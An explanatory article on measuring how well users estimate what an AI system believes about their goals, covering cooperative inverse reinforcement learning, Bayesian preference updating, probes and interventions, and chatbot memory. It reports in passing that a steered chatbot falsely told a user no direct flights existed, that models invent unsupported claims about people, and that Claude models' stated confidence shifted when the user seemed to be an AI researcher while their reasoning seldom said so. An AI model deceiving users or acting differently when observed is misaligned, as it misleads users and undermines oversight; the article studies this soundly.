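# How accurately users infer what an AI system believes about their goals

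## What it means to know what an AI system believes about you

Many AI systems act on a person's behalf, based on what they infer the person wants. A household robot infers this from how its owner lays a table, a video service from what a viewer finishes, and a chatbot from hints in earlier conversations. The person usually cannot see what the system has inferred, so they guess from its behaviour, and the guess affects whether they correct the system or leave it alone. Researchers in robotics, human–computer interaction and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want) have all encountered the question of how accurate these guesses are.

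For example, an assistant that books travel might weigh time, cost, comfort and privacy. Each has a share of importance, and the shares add up to 1.

| | Time | Cost | Comfort | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's goals (θ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| System's belief (m) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| User's estimate (e) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The *user's goals* are what the user wants from the system, in this case mostly speed. The *system's belief* is what the system now thinks those goals are and how sure it is. In this case, it thinks the user is a bargain hunter. The *user's estimate* is what the user thinks the system's belief is.

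*System error* is the distance between the system's belief and the user's goals. The assistant's weight is 0.30 too low for time and 0.20 too high for cost. The *estimation gap* is the distance between the user's estimate and the system's belief. The user thinks the assistant gives time a weight of 0.45, but it gives 0.20. Combining four such differences into one score requires choosing a formula. The estimate is much closer to the user's goals than to the system's belief, as if the user had assumed that the assistant's belief matched their priorities.

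*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinctions for a game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across a dangerous map. The commander has a percentage weight for each of four goals, such as saving time and collecting resources. The scouts infer those weights from the proposals the commander accepts or rejects, and the commander forms a view of what the scouts have inferred.

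### Four cases

*Corrective feedback* is anything a user does to change the system's belief about their goals, such as a rejection, an edit or an instruction. Whether a user gives it depends on whether they think the belief is wrong, and they may miss a real error or see one that isn't there.

| The system's belief is | The user thinks it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | No correction, and no need for one |
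| right | wrong | Needless corrections, which can spoil a good belief |
| wrong | right | Missing corrections |
| wrong | wrong | Corrections, though perhaps of the wrong thing |

The travel user is in the third row. Their estimate nearly matches their goals, so they see little to fix, and the assistant keeps overweighting cost. The fourth row is riskier than it looks, because a user who suspects the assistant of ignoring privacy will try to fix a weight that is already correct at 0.10 and leave the weight on cost unchanged.

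When users think the system is right about their goals, their estimate of its belief is close to those goals. The estimation gap is the difference between that estimate and what the system actually believes. A survey item such as "this assistant understands what I want" therefore does not measure the gap, and the travel user would probably agree with it. Sanneman and Shah (2021) state in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people can teach an agent more efficiently when they can see where its understanding of their goals is wrong or incomplete.

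### How a system comes to hold a belief about goals

The weights are used in a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve a goal. Suppose a direct flight scores 0.9 for time and 0.3 for cheapness, a flight with a long layover scores 0.3 and 0.9, and both score 0.5 for comfort and for privacy. Under the user's goals, the direct flight's total is 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the layover's is 0.50. Under the system's belief about those goals, the totals are 0.49 for the direct flight and 0.64 for the layover, so the assistant proposes the layover. The user expected the direct flight and may well explain the surprise by assuming that the direct seats had sold out.

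A system that is unsure of a user's weights can spread probability over several candidate sets. Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of traveller. Time-first travellers have exactly this user's weights, and cost-first travellers have (0.125, 0.50, 0.275, 0.10). The assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 on time-first and 0.8 on cost-first. The average of the two sets of weights in those proportions is m.

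Now the user turns down the layover and books the direct flight. Suppose a time-first traveller would do this 80% of the time and a cost-first traveller 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability (the *prior*) by the chance of the observed choice (the *likelihood*), which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for time-first and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for cost-first. Rescaled to add to 1, the new probabilities (the *posterior*) are 0.5 and 0.5. The average weight on time rises from 0.20 to about 0.31, and the weight on cost falls from 0.45 to about 0.38. Cost still has the larger weight, so the assistant would still propose the layover if it had to choose between the same two flights, and the user would see no sign that its belief had changed substantially. A second such choice would raise the probability of time-first to 0.8 and switch the recommendation to the direct flight.

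To predict how an assistant will respond to correction, a user also needs to know how certain it is. An assistant with all its probability on m would have made the same first proposal, but no choice by the user would ever shift its belief. The average is often enough for a single decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a robot with no further chance to learn does best by acting on its average estimate of the goal.

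Flight booking is a common test bed for this kind of inference. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent estimates weights over features such as carrier and price from what users tell it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built an assistant that updates by Bayes' rule over 624 possible simulated users, starting with equal probability on each. In each round, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. After five rounds, it picked the user's preferred flight from new sets of three 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. No system could do better on the same evidence, so some errors after a handful of choices don't mean a system is faulty. Off-the-shelf language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, did considerably worse, and most barely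 improved after the first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes one shortcut such models take, which is to assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. A travel assistant that did this would err in the same direction as the one above.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea from single choices to whole courses of action. It uses a record of what someone did to infer the reward function they were pursuing. The record alone rarely identifies a single reward function, because many fit the same behaviour. Designers therefore have to add an assumption about how people choose, usually that they pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. The 80% and 20% in the travel example are one such assumption. If those figures are wrong, the system will reach a wrong belief even if it updates correctly.

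Commercial recommenders seldom store anything as legible as four weights. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that had supplied user representations for all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months. It takes in a person's watch history and search queries and produces a long list of numbers (an *embedding*) that summarises the user, along with a set of codes for interests the user is likely to pursue next. The model is trained to predict what people watch over the following 24 hours, with more weight on watches that score well on engagement. No entry in the list stands for "wants to save time". Meta's system, described in *Mosaic* (2026), spreads its representation of a user across separate models, each of which learns a different facet of the user's behaviour. Any statement about what a recommender believes about someone's goals is therefore an interpretation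 of these numbers, and a prediction of what a person will watch can be accurate without matching what they want from the service.

Written memory is one of two places where a chatbot can hold information about the user. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT keeps details that users ask it to remember and can also draw on past chats, so a remark about liking Thai food may affect a later lunch suggestion. The Decoder reports that users can open and correct a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them, sorted into categories such as travel. The summary is incomplete, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

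A model's beliefs about a user can also be found in its internal activity while it writes a reply. Interpretability researchers speak of a *user model*, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal estimate of the user's intent, which changed whether it refused the same request. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues studied a model that Qiu and colleagues had trained on the flight task. They decoded its belief about the user's preferences from its middle layers. When they inserted a different belief there, the model's recommendations partly changed to match.

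This kind of decoding relies on a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) showed that a user's wording alone predicts age, gender, education and socioeconomic status almost as well as some widely cited probes do. Accuracy at that level therefore cannot establish that the chatbot has any representation of its user.

### Questions that are easy to confuse with this one

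A person can understand how a system works without knowing what it believes about them. Someone who had studied the YouTube model could explain how it turns a viewing history into an embedding, but not know what their own embedding implies. Psychologists call a person's working picture of a system a *mental model*. A good one helps, but it describes how the system works and not necessarily what the system currently believes about one user. Much work on explainable AI has the same limit. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it mostly explains a fixed decision model to a person, whereas their scouts revise their beliefs about the commander throughout the game, so the commander has to keep updating their estimate of those beliefs.

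A system's belief about the user's goals is also distinct from the objective its makers gave it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. Similarly, a travel assistant that earned commission could be exactly right about the user's goals and still push an expensive hotel. A user who concluded that the assistant believed they wanted luxury would be misreading its belief, because the recommendation came from its objective.

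Trusting an assistant is also different from knowing what it believes. The travel user trusts the assistant because of a mistake, while another user might distrust an assistant because they know precisely what it believes. Yuan and colleagues measured trust separately from participants' sense of how well the scouts had inferred their goals.

### The game in which the person can see the belief

The standard formal model of a person teaching a machine their goals is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. It describes a game that a human and a robot play as a team. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities with which actions change the state, a set of possible goals, a reward function that depends on the goal, a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount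 that makes later rewards count for less. Both players know the starting distribution and see each other's actions, but only the human sees the goal. Both receive the reward that the human's goal defines, so both gain when the human teaches the robot the goal.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, they would make two staples when working alone. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would take this as a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, even though this is worth 0.02 less on their own turn. But they can only see this by working out what the robot will conclude.

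The general result is similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's actions depend only on the state of the world and the robot's belief, and the human's actions depend on those two things and the goal that only the human knows. The human's strategy therefore treats the robot's belief as known. This is justified in the model because anyone who knows the starting distribution, sees every action and knows how the robot updates can compute its belief at each step.

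Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, state the assumption openly. They concede that a real person cannot observe the robot's belief, and then suppose that she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour. Their human chooses an action a_H with a probability that follows

P(a_H) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where s is the state of the task, a_R is the robot's action, b_R is the robot's belief, Q is the best result the pair can expect from there, and β sets how reliably she picks good options. The true b_R appears in the formula, and her estimate of it does not.

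A kitchen simulation shows how much depends on knowing what the robot believes. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, the robot infers that she doesn't want salad and switches to soup. With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human, pairs that reasoned this way cooked the right meal 97% of the time. The figure was 46% when the human ignored what the robot might learn from her actions and the robot interpreted them on that assumption. The simulated humans in the more successful pairs knew the robot's belief and took it into account. A person who thought the robot already believed she wanted soup would have no reason to send it a signal.

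Later work kept the assumption, partly because it makes the mathematics manageable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relies on the human having full information. The planner can then compute her best reply directly, without searching every possible rule linking goals to actions. The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still gives both players the starting distribution, so that either can compute the robot's belief.

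The travel user would need to know that the assistant began at 0.2 and 0.8, that it reads a booking as 80% against 20% evidence, and how to do the calculation. A YouTube viewer would need to know far more. Fisac and colleagues allow for misjudgement by treating it as noise in the human's actions, which is reasonable if people's errors scatter around the true belief. But the travel user places the system's belief too close to their own goals, and a person who errs that way will teach too little every time. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, call the assumption unrealistic and give their simulated human a separate estimate of the robot's belief. Only measurement can show how far real people's estimates stray, and it has to begin with the system's belief itself.

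## Finding out what the system believes

Researchers need to know the system's belief before they can score a user's estimate of it. The travel example gave the belief as a number, but few real systems store their beliefs in a form that is so easy to read. A *readout* is a procedure that extracts the belief, and any error in it carries over into the estimation gap. If a readout put the assistant's weight on time at 0.40 when the true figure was 0.20, the user who guessed 0.45 would appear to be off by only 0.05 instead of 0.25.

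How hard it is to find out what a system believes depends on the type of system. Robots that learn preferences usually compute a probability distribution over those preferences, which their designers can inspect. For recommenders and chatbots, researchers have to choose among several partial substitutes for such a distribution, and these can disagree with one another.

### Robots with an explicit belief

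Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied robots that learn by showing a person two motions and asking which they prefer. In their running example, a robot arm is learning how to put away dishes. Like the travel assistant, the arm scores each option by a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table. After each answer, it updates its probability distribution over the possible weights, θ, which can be read directly from the software.

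But hardly anyone could state such a distribution, so it is a poor target for users' guesses. Habibian and colleagues translate it into behaviour. For each possible θ, they find the motion that scores highest. They calculate the mean and standard deviation (the *spread*) of each feature across those motions, giving more weight to the likelier values of θ. In their example, the robot is sure where to stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them. Its distance from the stack has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0, while its carrying height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A person could say, "it knows where they go, but not how high to lift them".

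The same method works for the travel assistant, which began with a probability of 0.2 that the traveller was time-first and 0.8 that they were cost-first. The direct flight is best for time-first travellers and has a time score of 0.9. The layover is best for cost-first travellers and has a time score of 0.3. The mean time score is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. For cheapness, the direct flight scores 0.3 and the layover 0.9, so the mean is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78.

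| Direct flights the user has booked | Probability of time-first | Time score: mean (spread) | Cheapness score: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.78 (0.24) |
| One | 0.5 | 0.60 (0.30) | 0.60 (0.30) |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.78 (0.24) | 0.42 (0.24) |

The summary changes after one booking even though the recommendation doesn't, which makes it a better target than the recommendation alone.

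It also loses information. Neither flight has a time score of 0.42, so the mean describes a flight the assistant would never book. The spread for comfort is always zero because the two flights are equally comfortable, even though the assistant is unsure whether the user's weight on comfort is 0.15 or 0.275. A spread of zero means only that this uncertainty makes no difference to the options considered. To test whether users understand how much the assistant thinks they care about comfort, researchers have to include flights that differ in comfort.

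### Recommenders

Some recommenders show users a list of their supposed interests. This is the easiest readout to compare with a user's estimate, because both are in ordinary words. However, the list may have little to do with the ranking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and Google sort users into broad interest segments for advertisers. These segments can be useful for that purpose even if they are much cruder than the embedding behind a ranking. The service may also compute the list and the ranking separately from the same viewing history. The two would then tend to agree, but deleting "cycling" from the list might remove the bicycle advertisements and leave the cycling videos in place. To test whether the list affects the ranking, researchers would have to change one entry, keep the history and the available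 videos the same, and compare the rankings.

The internal vector is closer to the ranking but harder to interpret. *How Do Decoder-Only LLMs Perceive Users?* (2026) describes one way to make such a vector. A language model processes a user's data with a special marker in it, and the numbers in its final layer at that marker become the user's vector. The model turns possible answers to questions about the user into vectors in the same way, and training moves each user's vector closer to those of the right answers. Users couldn't guess the individual numbers, but researchers can compute which of two answers has a vector closer to the user's and ask the user to predict the result.

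The ranking a user sees reflects more than the service's beliefs about them. A thriller may be at the top because the service believes this viewer likes thrillers, because it is popular, or because it keeps people on the site. Comparing how the service ranks the same videos for this viewer and for an average user removes some of these influences, and the remaining differences are a better indication of what the service believes about this viewer.

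Designers could avoid much of the problem by having the system use the same profile that users can read. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) turns film and shopping histories into text profiles that aim to retain everything needed to predict a user's choices. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (2025) trains a model that summarizes users together with a reward model that relies on the summaries, which improved predictions of users' preferences by 3–10%. If a recommender ranked items using only such a text, the visible profile would determine the ranking, and anyone could check its effect by editing a sentence.

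### What chatbots store about their users

A chatbot's memory entries seem to show directly what the system believes about a user, since they are plain sentences about that person. Dash and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. Of the 80 people, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total. Many entries concerned goals. About half (52%) described a mental state, and 73% of those recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and aspirations.

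Only 84 entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones. Even so, a user who recalled only what they had asked ChatGPT to save would miss nearly everything in its memory.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the entries are grounded in what users said. That figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history. The history included earlier memory entries, so one mistaken entry could make a later one look well supported. On average, only 47% of an entry's words appeared in the message that triggered it. As a more informative check, the researchers used GPT-4o to rate whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated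 or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some low ratings arose because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. Others arose because ChatGPT inferred more than the user had said, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana."

A memory entry can accurately record what the user said and still be a poor guide to what the system believes about the user's goals. The entry may have no effect on later replies, while past chats that never produced an entry may affect them. Researchers can test an entry's influence by deleting it, repeating the same request and comparing the replies.

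Models can also claim far more about a person than they have been told. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and one or two hobbies. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a recommendation letter and describing the person's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged each claim they made about the person. It counted a claim as acceptable if it restated a fact or went one common-sense step further, and as unsupported if it relied on a stereotype or had no basis. A human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable or unsupported. Of the 143,616 claims, 42% were unsupported, and individual models ranged from 35% to 49%.

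The share was 27% for gifts and 58% for descriptions of homes, which the three facts rarely touched on. Not all of these claims are beliefs. A model writing a convincing recommendation letter will invent achievements because letters need them, just as a person might. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked fewer than 5% of their answers as incorrect.

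A pilot test of memory gave more worrying results. Two invented users each began with three facts and then had eight rounds of conversation with each model. The model updated a written profile of the user after every round. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. Nine of the 12 models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its entries each time.

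Models were told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which explains some of the growth. They could still withdraw an inference that turned out to be wrong, but Sun and colleagues found no case of a model doing so because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in a profile even after the user had described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Two users are too few for precise growth rates, but the example shows that a profile can contain conflicting statements, and readers can't tell from it which of them the model will act on.

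### Asking the chatbot

The easiest way to find out what a chatbot believes the user wants is to ask it, but its answer may not reflect what shapes its other replies.

Sun and colleagues tested one kind of self-report by having each model label the claims in its own texts. Qwen3-8B labelled 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge labelled 49%. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58%, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that labelled fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to have more unsupported claims according to the judge. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true correlation could be close to zero. Either way, a low self-reported figure is no reason to choose one model over another. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ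 in how strictly they label, and that lenient ones call almost any guess reasonable.

Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. Given one response from the worse half of a model's output and one from the better half, using the model's own labels to pick the worse one would be correct 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model's written reasoning is also limited evidence of what it believes about a user. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models details of 280 users and measured how their behaviour changed. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, the model's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Its reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The researchers could see only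 summaries of the reasoning, and they studied users' identities instead of their goals. Still, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention the user, that is weak evidence that the model has drawn no conclusions about them.

### Training a probe and testing what it reads

Researchers who can see a model's activations can train a probe. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to show users what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations, each with a user who had an assigned attribute, so they knew the correct label for each one. They added the start of a sentence about the user's attribute to the end of each conversation, ran the text through the chatbot, and recorded the activations at the last token, which were 5,120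 numbers per layer.

The probe computes p = σ(w · x). It multiplies each activation in x by a weight in w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the function σ. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time in these tests.

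This accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the chatbot may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe how the replies change. Chen and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction given by a probe's weights, to represent a user with a different attribute. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, a chatbot that had been suggesting direct flights to Hawaii claimed that there were none.

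Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's own messages. These probes read attributes slightly less accurately than the first set but were better at changing replies. Interventions with the first set worked for 80% to 93% of the test questions, depending on the attribute, and interventions with the second set worked for 93% to 100%.

A more precise intervention swaps information between two inputs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction a probe found for birth year by taking the part of the activations along that direction from one input and inserting it into another. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts for the second input should move towards that of the first. Probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to find directions that fail this kind of test.

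Probes can also fail outside the setting they were trained in. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from simple random processes, for which researchers can calculate the correct belief at every step. Probes recovered those beliefs well from language models' activations, but a probe trained on one process worked well only on similar ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* found the same weakness with chatbot users. Probes trained on messages with explicit cues about the user scored about 0.98 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them.

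The labels in that last comparison came from asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers varied the wording and order of the options and averaged the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. These labels suit a study of the estimation gap better than labels based on who the user really is, because a probe that is right about the user can be wrong about what the model believes.

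### Probing for goals

Much of this research covers demographics. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found representations of the same four attributes in several open chatbots. Work on what users want is newer. The 13 attributes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* include whether a user is looking for truth, confirmation or persuasion. The flight-booking study by Tsvilodub and colleagues remains the closest to the travel example because it decoded preferences between options.

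*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a probe could identify if people sharing something they had made wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about objects such as a birdhouse. The messages in each pair opened differently, with the sender either expressing pride or asking for blunt comments, but ended with identical words. Kwon trained the probe on seven phrasings of these openings and tested it on an eighth. The probe scored 100% in all six models, while a classifier given only the words scored 48%, no better than chance. In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference and mentioned only that the object was, for example, a birthday present or part of a portfolio. The probe still identified the goal 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone.

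The models' replies did not always reflect what the probe could detect. In three of the six models, only 57% to 65% of replies to people who wanted recognition avoided unsolicited feedback; in the other three, 82% to 93% did. Changing the activations of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, raised its figure from 65% to 98%, so the information could affect its replies. An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted also raised the figure, to 93%, even though the model already represented that goal internally.

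Scoring is difficult when the probe and the chatbot's behaviour disagree. Suppose someone shares a birdhouse, receives a list of improvements and concludes that the chatbot thought they wanted criticism. Their estimate is wrong according to the probe, but it correctly describes how the chatbot treated them. Researchers who want to know whether the person will notice that the chatbot needs correcting should score the estimate against the chatbot's behaviour. The probe helps explain why the behaviour went wrong.

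### Inferring a belief from behaviour

Behavioural tests need no access to activations. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends a conversation with a question whose answer depends on an attribute of the user. Asking where to renew a driving licence, for instance, can show which country the model assumes the user lives in. Another model judges what each of several replies presupposes about the user, and the average of these judgements is the *revealed belief*.

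Researchers could do something similar with the travel assistant by offering it flights that differ only in time and cost. With weights of 0.20 on time and 0.45 on cost, it should choose a flight that scores 0.1 worse on cost only if that flight scores more than 0.225 better on time. Under the user's own goals, a time gain of more than 0.05 would be enough. The point at which the assistant switches flights reveals the ratio between the two weights. If it also earned commission, the switching point would reflect that too.

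The test questions can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, they found two prompts that worked well for inferring gender with the smaller of two models, but none for the larger model or for any other attribute.

They also trained a *decoder*, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. On real conversations, it identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the smaller Llama model directly. It agreed with that model's revealed belief 73% of the time. If a study used the decoder as its answer key, a person who predicted the revealed belief perfectly would therefore score only 73%. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang et al., 2025) also found that decoders can accurately identify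 what a model has inferred about its user.

### Whether a chatbot has a single belief

A chatbot may have no stable picture of the user to read. It might form whatever picture suits the current request, as Sun and colleagues' models did when they were cautious in answering questions and inventive in writing letters. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, an exploratory study, found that when models' instructions conflicted with evidence about the user, they sometimes adapted to the user and sometimes kept a mistaken picture. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* acknowledges that the beliefs it extracts may depend on how the model is asked. If so, a user could have a large estimation gap under one readout and almost none under another.

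Choi and colleagues accept that a model's "true" representation of a user may not be well defined, but they consider a readout good enough for most purposes if it predicts what the model does, including after interventions. By this standard, a readout is valid only for the behaviour it predicts. One that predicts which flights an assistant will choose may be useless for predicting the tone of its emails. This rules out claims about what a chatbot believes in general, but researchers can still measure how well users understand the belief that guides a particular task.

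To test validity in this sense, researchers should choose the behaviour in advance and check whether the readout predicts it in examples that were not used to build the readout. Because probes transfer poorly, these examples should include new kinds of request as well as new wordings of old ones. Repeating the test later in the conversation shows whether the belief has lasted.

The predictions also have to beat simple alternatives. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, the internal vectors for different users were so similar that they mostly described a default user, who was male, European and middle-income. If a travel assistant assumes that everyone wants the cheapest flight, the readout "wants to save money" will predict its choices well but contain nothing specific to the user. Choi and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only training examples in which information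 about the user raised the probability of the correct attribute above the model's default.

An intervention then tests whether the behaviour depends on what the readout measures. It needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, because disturbing a model's activations can alter its replies for unrelated reasons. In Kwon's work, a probe could tell whether people describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help 71% to 86% of the time. But in the two models Kwon tested, random changes affected the number of unsolicited solutions about as much as changes along the probe's direction did. The probe had found information about the goal, but there was no evidence that the replies depended on it.

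When different readouts pass these tests for different behaviours, researchers should report a separate estimation gap for each, because a user may know which flight the assistant will book but be wrong about what it will tell the hotel.

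## Asking users for their estimate and scoring it

Measuring the estimation gap requires a readout of the system's belief and the user's estimate of that belief. To get the estimate, researchers have to ask users a question like "How important does the assistant think cost is to you?" Small changes in wording can change what the answers measure. If asked "How well does the assistant understand you?", users rate the assistant's quality. They could take "How much does the assistant care about cost?" to be about the objective its developers gave it.

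Ratings of "understanding" may measure something other than whether users know what a system believes about their goals. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people taught a robot their preferences and rated how easy its questions were, how well they understood the purpose of the questions, and how well they could express what the robot needed to learn. Such ratings can help designers write better questions, but a participant could give the highest rating on all three and still not know what the robot had concluded.

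### Four ways of asking

The most direct format gives the user one slider for each goal, and the sliders must add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues used it in their scout game, where moving one slider rescaled the others in proportion unless the player had locked them. The answer has the same form as m, so researchers can compare the two goal by goal. But users have to give a figure for every goal, even if they have a view on only one. If four sliders start at 25% and a user only raises time to 45%, the other three fall to about 18% each, and researchers record four estimates although the user expressed one opinion. Sliders also don't capture how sure the system is.

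Users can estimate that certainty by rating how well the system has learned each preference. Habibian and colleagues used a scale from 1 (the robot is completely unsure about this preference) to 5 (it fully understands it). This format doesn't capture the content of the belief. A user could correctly give carrying height a 5 but think the robot had learned to keep the dishes low when it had learned to lift them high. There is also no exact conversion between a rating of 4 and a spread of 0.3. Habibian and colleagues therefore checked whether average ratings fell on the right side of the midpoint, and whether people gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was uncertain about than to the others.

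Researchers can ask users to predict the system's next choice instead of giving a number. Such predictions are close to what matters in practice, since a user who foresees a bad booking can prevent it. However, many different beliefs lead to the same choice, and users can predict correctly for the wrong reason. A traveller who thinks the direct flight has sold out will correctly predict that the assistant will propose the layover, without learning anything about how it weighs cost.

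Open interviews can bring up ideas the researchers didn't think to list, such as a user's theory that the assistant avoids one airline because of an old complaint. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring human mental models of robots through explicitation interviews*, questioned three people in depth after they watched a video of a home-assistance robot with dog-like cues. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) asked non-technical people to describe how a robot learns, before and after they trained one themselves. But an interview gives no number to compare with m. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, in *PPS*, considered asking people directly to describe their beliefs about a robot and decided against it. People often understood too little to put a belief into words, and when they could, the words were hard to translate into probabilities. Interviews are probably most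 useful at the start of a study, for finding out which goals the sliders should include.

A "don't know" option improves all of these formats, because without it a blind guess can't be distinguished from a belief. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users’ Mental Models of Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) separates the *completeness* of a person's picture of a robot (how many aspects they know about) from its *correctness* (how accurate they are about those aspects). A traveller who answers for two of the four goals and gets one right has a completeness of 50% and a correctness of 50%. If forced to guess the other two, the same person might score from 25% to 75% overall.

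### When to ask, and what asking changes

A system's belief changes as it learns, so researchers have to record that belief when they ask users for their estimate. In the travel example, one booking raises the assistant's average weight on time from 0.20 to 0.31, so an estimate of 0.30 is off by 0.10 before the booking and by 0.01 after it. Gebellí and colleagues recommend measuring as often as possible, and at least before people first use a robot, at the end, and before and after any long break. The measurement before first use captures preconceptions, which could otherwise be mistaken for something people learned from the system.

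Human-factors researchers measure how well operators keep track of a situation by either pausing the task to ask questions or giving them a survey afterwards. Pausing lets researchers ask about one of the system's beliefs while it is fresh in the person's mind. A survey doesn't interrupt the task, but it relies on memory, and the person may blend beliefs the system held at different times.

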